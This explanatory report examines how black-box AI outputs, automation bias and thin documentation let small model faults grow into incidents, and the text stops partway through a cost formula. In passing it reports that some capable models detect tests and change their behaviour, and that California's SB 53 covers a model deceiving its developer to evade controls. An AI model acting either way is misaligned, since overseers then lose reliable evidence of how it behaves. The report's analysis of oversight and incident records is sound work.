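# How reliance on black-box AI outputs and poor model documentation turn small faults into major incidents

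## What are black-box outputs, model documentation and AI incidents?

AI systems often make small mistakes, and people usually correct them with little trouble. Some grow into serious failures because people act on outputs they cannot check and lack the records needed to notice the mistake, find its cause, stop it and repair it. In some cases, though, the records existed and nobody acted on them.

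In this report, a model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. A system is the model together with the software around it, including screens, filters, instructions and data connections. A model's output may be a score, a label, a diagnosis or a page of text, and it is a black-box output if the user cannot see how the model arrived at it. Model documentation means all the written records of what a model is, how it behaves, how it has changed and what it did in use, from the summary a developer publishes at release to an engineer's note that someone changed a setting.

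### Three sources of opacity

Researchers call the black-box property opacity. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, lists them as intentional concealment (secrecy), technical illiteracy (the user's lack of technical skill) and cognitive mismatch (the model's complexity).

The simplest kind of black box results from secrecy, when the developer keeps the training data, the method or the test results inside the organisation. For example, a lender may turn a customer down because of a score whose formula the scoring company treats as a trade secret. American courts have faced the same problem with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue using COMPAS although the court could not verify the method, but it required written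 warnings and barred judges from letting the score decide a sentence. The obstacle to checking COMPAS is legal, since, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the tool is a statistical model that any reviewer with statistical training could assess if given access.

Some programs are opaque only to people who lack the skill to read them. A landlord who can't read code may have the complete source code of a tenant-screening program and learn nothing from it, while a programmer might work out in an hour how it screens applicants.

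Even the engineers who build a model may be unable to explain its outputs, because the model is too complex. Suppose a phone files a photograph of a dog under "cats". The engineers can print out every number inside the sorting model, but those numbers do not amount to a reason that a person could follow. Training adjusts a very large number of quantities at once to fit the data, whereas people explain things by a few causes that they can name. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people competent to understand a system in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections and weights (the numbers a model learns) to go through. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes not knowing how a finished model gets from an input to a prediction from not knowing how training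 produced that model. The second problem matters for repair, because a developer who cannot tell how training produced a fault has little assurance that more training will remove it.

Documentation helps most when a system is opaque because of secrecy, provided the developer is willing or obliged to disclose information. It can also help readers who lack technical skill if the writer keeps them in mind. *Data Cards* (2022), a proposal for describing datasets, warns that dense technical language makes the documentation itself opaque to people outside the field.

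When a model is too complex to understand, documentation cannot explain its outputs, because the developer cannot explain them either. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found no information on explainability in any of the model cards it examined. Whether software can provide the explanations is disputed. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that explanations built into a system can address both the user's lack of skill and the model's complexity. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) still describes learned models as relatively incomprehensible, though researchers have developed many explanation techniques.

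A developer can document a complex model's behaviour as seen from outside: how often it was right in tests, on which kinds of case, and what has changed since. A user with those facts still cannot see how the model reached an answer, but she has some grounds for deciding whether to rely on it. However, Rost observes that recent models among the most capable general-purpose ones can detect a test and adjust their behaviour to it. When they do, even an accurate record of test results may be a poor guide to how they behave in use.

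### Justified reliance and over-reliance

Relying on an opaque system can be reasonable. Most cooks trust a meat thermometer without knowing how its sensor works, because the maker calibrated it and its readings have been right so far. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper on the use of opaque methods in astronomy, draws on an account of such trust called computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma applied the account to AI in 2021. On their view, a researcher may justifiably believe an opaque system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The 2026 paper treats how to evaluate an opaque method in a particular setting as a separate question, and answering it is the hard part for anyone running a real service.

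Over-reliance is accepting a model's wrong output when the person could have known or checked that it was wrong. Suppose a housing association uses a model to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. The supplier tested it on requests in English, and it agreed with experienced staff on 98% of them. A clerk who passes on its labels for English requests is relying on a tested system, and the association can plan for the 2% that go wrong, for example by having someone reread any request that mentions gas or smoke.

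Suppose a tenant writes in Polish about a smell of gas, and the model labels the request routine. If the clerk has a translation on her screen and forwards the request without reading it, she has over-relied on the model. If she has no translation and nobody told her that the tests covered only English, she does not meet the definition, because she could not have known the label was wrong or checked it. The failure then belongs to whoever gave her the tool without telling her about the tests. With one line about this in the documentation, she could have caught the mistake.

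Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. It causes much over-reliance. A writer using a spelling checker, for example, may accept a wrong correction or miss a misspelling because the program did not underline it. Researchers have measured this bias in experiments with pilots, clinicians and others.

### Four kinds of record

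The records that bear on a fault fall into four kinds, and each answers a question that the others leave open.

| Record | Question it answers | In the housing example |
|---|---|---|
| Documents written before release | What is the system for, how did it do in tests, and where should nobody use it? | The tests covered requests in English only |
| Change records | What is different since the system last worked? | The supplier replaced the translation component on 3 March |
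| Runtime logs | What did the system do in this case, and in which others? | Since 3 March, 41 requests in Polish carry the label "routine" |
| Records of anomalies and incidents | Has anyone seen this before, and what did they decide? | A clerk reported an odd label on 6 March; nobody took it up |

Even an excellent document written in January does not help anyone find a change made in March. People can use a log to identify which 41 tenants to telephone, but they need more than the log to work out why the labels went wrong.

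Documents written before release have the longest history in AI. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) credits datasheets for data and model cards for models with pioneering the practice, and notes that organisations fill them in very unevenly. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018 to standardise how people document datasets. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards the same year, in a paper formally published in 2019. According to *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), they urged developers to report details of the training data and state the model's scope of use, including applications they do not recommend. Their example was a card for Perspective API, a tool that scores online comments for abuse. Model cards were meant to be short. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes "a page or two" that would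 help less technical users judge whether a model suits their purpose and compare it with others.

A model card covers only the model, but people use whole systems. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis and wheels. The paper credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet. A system card generally covers the system's intended use, details of the model and its data, evaluation results, and known limitations and biases. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long system cards for their most capable models, with sections on safety tests. Meta has issued 22 for the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, written for general readers. Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose, and Google puts comparable material into model cards and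 separate safety documents. There is no common format, which makes it hard for buyers to compare products.

A change record is a dated entry that states what someone changed in a model, prompt (the text instruction a model receives), setting, tool or data source, who changed it and why. Rollback, the return to an earlier version known to work, depends on this record to identify that version. Often the people who need the record do not have it. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes that developers who build on an AI service seldom handle the model or its data directly and instead use an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The housing association in the example would not see the supplier's record of the 3 March change unless the supplier shared it.

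A runtime log is an automatic record of a system's inputs, outputs, actions and version while in use. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), an investigator reconstructing a failure needs to know how users interacted with the system, what actions any AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) took, and how their instructions or permissions changed. The investigator also needs the organisation's own records, such as design changes after release and who approved them. However, logs hold users' private data, and existing memory systems for agents may not support this kind of tracing. To notice a fault from a log, staff also need a baseline, which is a recorded measurement of normal behaviour. For example, staff who know that the usual number of routine labels is twelve can see that forty-one is abnormal.

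Anomaly and incident records describe what people noticed. An anomaly register lists odd behaviours and gives each one an owner, a severity and a decision, so that a report like the clerk's on 6 March is not forgotten. The register is still needed where monitoring is automatic. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also propose giving each known AI safety hazard a public identifier, as the security industry does for software vulnerabilities, so that users of the same model can tell whether they are looking at the same flaw.

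### Fault, near miss, incident and serious incident

A fault is any departure from what a system should do, even if it harms no one. The closest thing to an official list comes from the European Commission's draft guidance on the EU's AI Act. *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, gives the guidance's examples of an incident or malfunction: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Most faults of this sort lead to nothing worse. For example, if the housing model marks a dripping tap as urgent, a plumber arrives earlier than necessary.

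For what comes after a fault, the most widely used definitions are those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

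- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD kept this wording in its 2025 proposal for a common reporting format, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. On a natural reading, the word "indirectly" covers the most common pattern in black-box failures, where the model produces a wrong output and harm results when a person acts on it.

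A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have caused harm but did not. In the OECD scheme it falls under "AI hazard", the term for anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. In the housing example, the same fault could lead to a near miss, an incident or a serious incident. It is a near miss if the clerk spots the gas report in time and sends an engineer, an incident if the tenant spends a night in hospital, and a serious incident if she dies.

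Perset and Aranda included the phrase "series of events" in the definition because smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. They leave each jurisdiction to decide how severe an incident must be to count as serious.

Other definitions differ, and this matters in practice because some of them trigger legal duties to report. Sidhu and colleagues compared them and found that they differ mainly on whether to include harm that could have happened but did not. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, which excludes near misses. In SB 53, California's law on frontier models, a "critical safety incident" mostly requires harm too, but the term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the Californian definition.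 The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event". The gas report that the clerk caught would therefore qualify for the database and count as a hazard under the OECD definition, but it would not be a serious incident under the EU's.

These differences affect counts of AI incidents, which also have other limitations. The OECD compiles its count from international news outlets, and its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that this likely captures only a subset of incidents. The count misses faults that an organisation corrects quietly or never notices. There is also no agreement on how to define a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to record one incident or hundreds when the same fault recurs, or when one model harms many people through many separate products.

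## How does a small fault become a serious failure?

A small fault becomes a serious failure when wrong outputs keep reaching people and nobody puts them right. The path from one to the other has six steps:

1. A fault appears, often after someone has changed part of the system.
2. Nobody notices it.
3. People, or other software, act on the wrong outputs.
4. Staff learn that something is wrong but cannot find the cause.
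5. They cannot quickly stop the system or return it to a version that worked.
6. They cannot tell whose cases went wrong.

People keep acting on wrong outputs while staff look for the cause and try to stop the system, so the harm depends heavily on how long those two tasks take.

### How delay multiplies a fault

A simple model illustrates the effect of delay. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real organisation.

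wrong decisions = decisions per day × share wrong × (days to detect + days to diagnose + days to contain)

Suppose a system makes 5,000 decisions a day, and a fault causes it to get 1% of them, or 50, wrong. Two organisations run this system, but only one keeps good records.

| | Poor records | Good records |
|---|---|---|
| Days to detect | 90 | 7 |
| Days to diagnose | 30 | 2 |
| Days to contain | 10 | 1 |
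| Total days | 130 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions | 6,500 | 500 |

The organisation with poor records would have to cut its error rate from 1% to less than 0.08% to get down to 500 wrong decisions by improving the model alone. Noticing the fault 83 days sooner prevents 4,150 of its 6,000 extra wrong decisions, which is most of the difference between the two organisations.

The model assumes that the error rate stays constant and that staff correct none of the wrong outputs as they arrive. If staff correct half of them, both totals halve. The model also counts every wrong decision equally, although one missed gas leak matters more than a thousand reports of dripping taps sent to the wrong queue.

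### Where faults come from

Many faults begin with a change, and in machine learning a change to one part can alter how the rest behaves. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, call this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each input based on all the others, so if the values of one input shift, or an engineer adds or removes an input, the right weights for the rest may change too. The principle also applies to training settings and the choice of training data.

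Even an improvement can cause a fault. Suppose a temperature sensor reads two degrees low, and a heating model trained on its readings has learned to compensate. When a technician corrects the sensor, the model still compensates for the old error, and the rooms run cold. The technician's tests don't reveal the problem because they cover only the sensor. Sculley and colleagues, then at Google, warn that silent updates of this kind can take a lot of work to diagnose, particularly when one team owns the input and another owns the model.

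Opacity makes such faults hard to foresee. In ordinary software, standard tools can list which pieces of code depend on which others, but Sculley and colleagues found comparable tools for data far less common. An engineer may therefore be unable to tell which models a change will affect. A change record that both teams can read gives the people with cold rooms a date and a component to check, though it does not prevent the fault.

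The causes are often ordinary. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024 in services built on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). Among the severe incidents it studied in depth, 27.2% came from infrastructure problems such as worn-out processors, 24.5% from configuration problems and 21.5% from bugs in code. The rest came from incorrect use by customers and mistakes by operators. A faulty processor could make a model produce gibberish even though nothing was wrong with the model.

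### Why nobody notices

A conventional program often stops or displays an error message when it fails, but a model can return a wrong answer in the same form as a right one. Chen and colleagues put 14.5% of the severe incidents in a category called "invalid inference", in which the service ran without errors but returned a bad result. Users often had to report these incidents.

This helps explain why people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. False alarms also made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the generative AI services, compared with 3.8% in the others. Some of the gap may reflect how new the products were, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

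Organisations often respond to weak monitoring by asking a person to watch the system. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this tends to fail. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers had automated the routine work and left an operator to watch for trouble. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators record the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

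Bainbridge also argued that even an attentive operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and has poor grounds for overruling it if it was installed because human judgement was inadequate. She called this an "impossible task". The operator also needs to know what correct behaviour looks like. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that unskilled supervisors would not know what they were looking at or looking for.

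Automation can also hide a fault. An automatic controller may compensate for a failing part so well that operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. When a model labels a gas leak "routine", the failure is not obvious, because the label looks the same as a correct one.

### What a baseline saves

An organisation can check a sample of outputs by hand to see whether a model has got worse, but it needs a baseline to compare the results with. Suppose the error rate has risen from 2% to 3%. The organisation wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test with 80% power).

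If the old rate of 2% is on record, the number of outputs to check is

[(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ 0.01]² ≈ 1,400

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. If nobody recorded the old rate, staff must estimate it too, which adds uncertainty to the comparison. They then need about 3,000 checked outputs from each period, or 6,000 in all. A team that checks 50 outputs a day would finish in 28 working days with the recorded old rate and in 120 without it.

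The smaller figure is right only if the recorded rate is exact, so a baseline that rests on a few dozen checks saves much less. Without a baseline, the organisation also needs outputs from the earlier period to make the comparison. If it kept none and no longer has the old version of the model, it cannot make the comparison.

An average can hide a total failure for a small group. If every request from a group that sends 1% of the traffic goes wrong, and the error rate for everyone else stays at 2%, the overall rate rises only to about 3%. Staff who checked that group separately would see the problem after a few requests. Sculley and colleagues recommend breaking measurements down by group. They also suggest comparing how often the model predicts each label with how often that label actually occurs, a test that can run automatically. They found this test surprisingly useful, although a model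 that ignored its inputs and always predicted the average could pass it.

### When other people and software act on the output

A wrong label does no harm until someone uses it. Users may accept it because of automation bias, which experiments have explored, and documentation written before release could have described where the model is weak. In many organisations other software uses the label too. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers", systems that read a model's output without the knowledge of the team that runs it. In the housing example, a contractor's scheduling program might count the urgent repairs to decide how many engineers to keep on call. If the model labels too few requests urgent, the contractor will have too few engineers available, and the association may not know that the wrong labels caused the shortage. Nobody can warn the contractor, because there is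 no record of who uses the output.

Wrong outputs can also become training data. If the association trains the next version of the model on past labels, the model learns to label a smell of gas reported in Polish as routine. Sculley and colleagues call this a feedback loop, and note that loops are harder to detect when they develop gradually, for example because the team updates the model infrequently.

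After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general account of failures that spread in this way. Some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways no designer expected and no operator can follow. Some are also tightly coupled, which AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a patient-safety summary of Perrow's book, explains as meaning that a process, once begun, must finish within a certain time. Hospitals are both complex and tightly coupled, while many other health care organisations are only complex. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) defines a "normal accident" as one in which everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and set off a cascade. His remedy is to build systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others.

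When a system is tightly coupled, the delay in the delay formula is measured in minutes rather than days. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. At about $10 million a minute, the losses grew too fast for a weekly review of errors to help. For systems that take actions, Sculley and colleagues recommend automatic limits that raise an alert and bring in a person. Bainbridge goes further for failures that develop within seconds, arguing that nobody should build the process if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

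Perrow's theory also implies a limit to what documentation can achieve. A document written before release cannot list an interaction that nobody foresaw, although logs can help investigators reconstruct it afterwards. Yet Perrow did not think that most famous disasters were normal accidents. He attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and Fukushima to management failures, which complexity and coupling made worse. Fukushima's operator eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In a case like that, someone with authority has to decide to act, and another record would probably be ignored too.

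### Finding the cause

Once staff know that something is wrong, they have to find the cause. This can be hard with a generative AI service, because an odd output looks much the same whether it comes from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a badly written request. Chen and colleagues found that incidents in these services took about 70% longer to mitigate, on average, than those in other cloud services (1.12 time units against 0.65; Microsoft does not disclose the length of a unit). The researchers attribute part of the difference to the difficulty of tracing causes.

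Engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, a written procedure for a known type of problem. They also resolved incidents faster when a monitor reported them than when a person did. In one example, the monitor's alert included a list of failed calls, one of which showed that the application's security keys had expired. These comparisons don't prove that the guides saved time, because teams may write guides mainly for problems they already understand. But they are consistent with the expectation that engineers spend less time testing guesses when they can look up an answer.

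Opacity prevents engineers from diagnosing a fault in the most direct way, by tracing the reasoning back to where it went wrong. Bainbridge noted that operators can do this only if they can follow the computer's methods and keep up with its speed. Nobody can follow how most learned models reach their outputs, so engineers have to compare versions and conditions instead. That makes the change record the most useful document at this stage. If the housing association knows that its supplier replaced the translation component on 3 March, it can test that component first. Otherwise it has to consider the model, the prompt, the data connection and the clerks' own screens, each of which may be a different company's responsibility.

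Engineers may also fail to reproduce the fault. Sculley and colleagues point out that randomness in the algorithms and interactions with the outside world make it difficult to get the same result twice from a machine-learning system. A runtime log at least records what the system did the first time.

### Stopping the system

Engineers can sometimes contain a fault without understanding it. In the Microsoft incidents, code bugs caused 21.5% of failures, but code changes made up only 7.6% of fixes because writing and releasing new code takes time. Engineers used rollback in 15.2% of cases. For example, when an update proved incompatible, they returned customers in certain regions to an earlier version of the software that runs the model. They handled another 22.4% with improvised measures, such as blocking a malicious user or limiting the rate of requests.

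Rollback works only if somebody kept both the earlier version and the change record. Even then, a rollback is itself a change, so the CACE principle ("changing anything changes everything") still applies. Sculley and colleagues describe teams that build a second model to correct the outputs of the first, and sometimes a third to correct the second. If engineers restore an old version of the first model, the later models will correct errors it doesn't make. Undeclared consumers add to the risk, since a team that doesn't know who uses its model's outputs cannot predict the effects of switching the model off.

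An organisation that turns a system off also needs another way to do the work. Bainbridge observed that people lose skills they don't practise, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when he takes over. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual. A housing association could go back to sorting requests by hand within a day if its clerks still did some of the sorting. If they had stopped years ago, containing the fault might take longer than the ten days in the illustration.

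### Finding the people affected

Stopping the fault does not correct the decisions already made. Over 130 days, the organisation with poor records made 650,000 decisions, of which 6,500 were wrong. Without logs, it may know that about one decision in a hundred was wrong, but it cannot tell which ones to correct and can only wait for people to complain. Many will not, because they do not know that a model was involved or that it made a mistake.

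Logs make the search possible, though not always easy. If the log shows the version and language of each request, staff may be able to narrow the search to a few thousand cases. If the fault occurred at random and they had to check all 650,000 cases, the review would take about 54,000 hours at five minutes per case.

The European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's end date without defining it. Sidhu and colleagues note that this could mean the day the system was fixed or the day the harm stopped or was remedied. If a tenant's request stays in the wrong queue after the fix, the two dates may be months apart. The template also asks about harm to users, which in the housing example means the clerk rather than the tenant, who is the person at risk. The OECD's framework covers a wider range of people.

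### Do minor faults predict major ones?

The chain explains how one small fault can grow, but it does not follow that an organisation with many small faults is heading for a large one, or that fixing the small ones will prevent it. Specialists in workplace safety have argued over a similar claim since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published what people now call the accident triangle. He concluded from insurance and company files that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none.

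*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates two ideas in later versions of Heinrich's theory: that less severe incidents outnumber severe ones in a triangular ratio, and that similar causes underlie both. The second idea matters more for prevention, because removing the causes of minor accidents reduces major ones only if they share those causes.

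Critics doubt Heinrich's ratio. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety writer Fred Manuele found that Heinrich had revised it in later editions without explanation, and the original files no longer exist to be checked. The ratio also depends on the hazard. By one count from 1991, confined spaces produced only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death.

Critics also doubt that minor and serious accidents have the same causes. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recordable incidents in the US fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while deaths at work reached an eight-year high of 5,190. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the first figure is a rate and the second is a count that isn't adjusted for the number of people working. Insurance claims offer a closer comparison.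 *Dismantling the health and safety pyramid*, a University of Waikato blog post, reproduces figures cited by Manuele showing that claims under $2,000 fell by 37% between 1997 and 2003, while claims above $50,000 fell by only 7%. Rising medical costs may explain some of that gap, because they push similar injuries into higher price bands.

The triangle still has defenders. Yorio and Moore tested it with records from more than 25,000 workplaces. *The "Safety Triangle"* (NIOSH, 2018), an American government institute's summary of their study, concluded that the theory is useful but complicated. Heinrich wrote about similar accidents, and much of the dispute is about managers who applied his ratio to dissimilar ones. Preventing slips on a refinery's stairs is worthwhile, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent an explosion.

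A small AI fault is best read as a warning about failures that could come about in the same way. A mislabelled gas report that a clerk catches is good evidence that later gas reports may be mislabelled too, and another clerk may miss one. A hundred spelling mistakes in a chatbot's replies are little evidence of whether it will give dangerous medical advice. A fall in the number of minor faults may therefore be falsely reassuring if the organisation has fixed the easy ones and left the dangerous ones.

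### Why incident databases seldom reveal causes

Testing the claim directly for AI would require records of minor faults and near misses as well as disasters, with the causes of each. Public databases lack these records because they rely mainly on news reports and submissions from the public. Reporters can describe the harm, but they usually cannot see the logs or change records that would show why the system failed. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries routinely collect them.

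Researchers have tried to work around this gap. The AI Incident Database uses a classification of technical causes that marks each as "known" or "potential", but nobody has applied it to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues also cite a 2024 project by Simon Mylius that used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports. These inferences can suggest where to look, but an inference from a news story cannot establish, for example, that someone changed a setting the week before the incident.

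Official incident reports may eventually contain more detail about causes. Under the European Commission's template, reporters at first describe only what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the root cause in a final report. Under the OECD's framework, they state from the start whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and over-reliance is one of the categories. Reporters need good records of their own to answer these questions well.

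Chen and colleagues could analyse causes because they had Microsoft's internal files, which included engineers' discussions and the steps taken to fix each incident. For the in-depth part of the study, they selected severe incidents that already had a detailed explanation. Their percentages therefore describe failures that engineers at one large company could explain, and unexplained failures may have a different mix of causes.

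## Why do people act on outputs they cannot check?

People act on outputs they cannot check because checking takes effort, the tool is usually right, and a wrong answer often looks like a right one. Psychologists first described the problem in aviation. In most experiments on it, researchers give people a task and advice from a computer, deliberately make some of the advice wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong advice. The latest experiments use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

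### How often experts follow wrong advice

Even physicians who have studied the weaknesses of AI follow wrong advice from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of a language model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

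Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Using the tool was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Both groups took the course and had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped or whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

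An earlier study of mammograms found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

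| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiology residents, also found that residents with more training were much less susceptible.

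These results are consistent with earlier research. In *Automation Bias* (2012), a review of 74 studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt estimated that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. People also accept wrong outputs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

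To measure how people respond to wrong advice, experiments like these include far more of it than a good tool would give. In the mammography study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without a model whose displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). With the model, they corrected 477 diagnoses they had got wrong without it. They would have made fewer errors overall even if they had followed all 120 wrong predictions. A good tool can therefore reduce total errors while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

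### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes errors of commission, in which people act on incorrect guidance, and errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system issued no alert. In the housing example, a clerk who forwards the mislabelled gas report makes an error of commission. A supervisor who reads only the requests that the model marks urgent, and so misses the gas leak, makes an error of omission.

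Researchers know more about errors of commission because these are easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the method Goddard and colleagues proposed, which counts the cases in which a person changes a correct answer to match wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues used this approach with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using a guide to its wings and tail. Those who then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, could change their answer. When an AI gave wrong advice on an aircraft that participants could identify from the guide, members of the public had an estimated 18.2% chance of following it, and cadets 8.3%. The experiment could not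 measure omission, because participants who received no advice could not change their answer.

The cadets also responded to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. Among the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the statement about testing was unrelated to accuracy in this experiment, and documentation can also mislead people who take it seriously.

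Errors of omission may need their own safeguards. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran some of the early flight-simulation experiments, traced them mainly to lapses of vigilance, and traced errors of commission to a failure to consult other information and a belief that the computer's judgement was superior. A measure that reduces one kind of error can increase the other. Selective prediction, which withholds a model's output when the model is uncertain, removes some bad advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that it lessened the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which people miss a condition that is present. To find omissions, an organisation has to examine a sample of the cases that its system did not flag.

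### Effort, time pressure, fluency and accountability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. As evidence, it cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 2,784 online workers. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct one.

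Workers who had to enter the correct figure made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, against 66% for the other group). The extra work therefore made people more inclined to accept what they saw. That is a serious problem only if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, as it does with gas leaks.

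Workers missed some errors because they lacked the knowledge to check for them. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, and Beck and colleagues suggest that the workers may already have been doing their best. Telling reviewers who lack the necessary knowledge to be more careful would achieve little.

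Workers with favourable attitudes to AI let more errors through than sceptical workers did. However, fewer than half of the workers answered the survey on attitudes, and researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference.

A simple calculation shows why a sensible person may decide not to check. Checking is worthwhile for the user if

chance the output is wrong × chance the check catches it × cost of the error to the user > cost of the check

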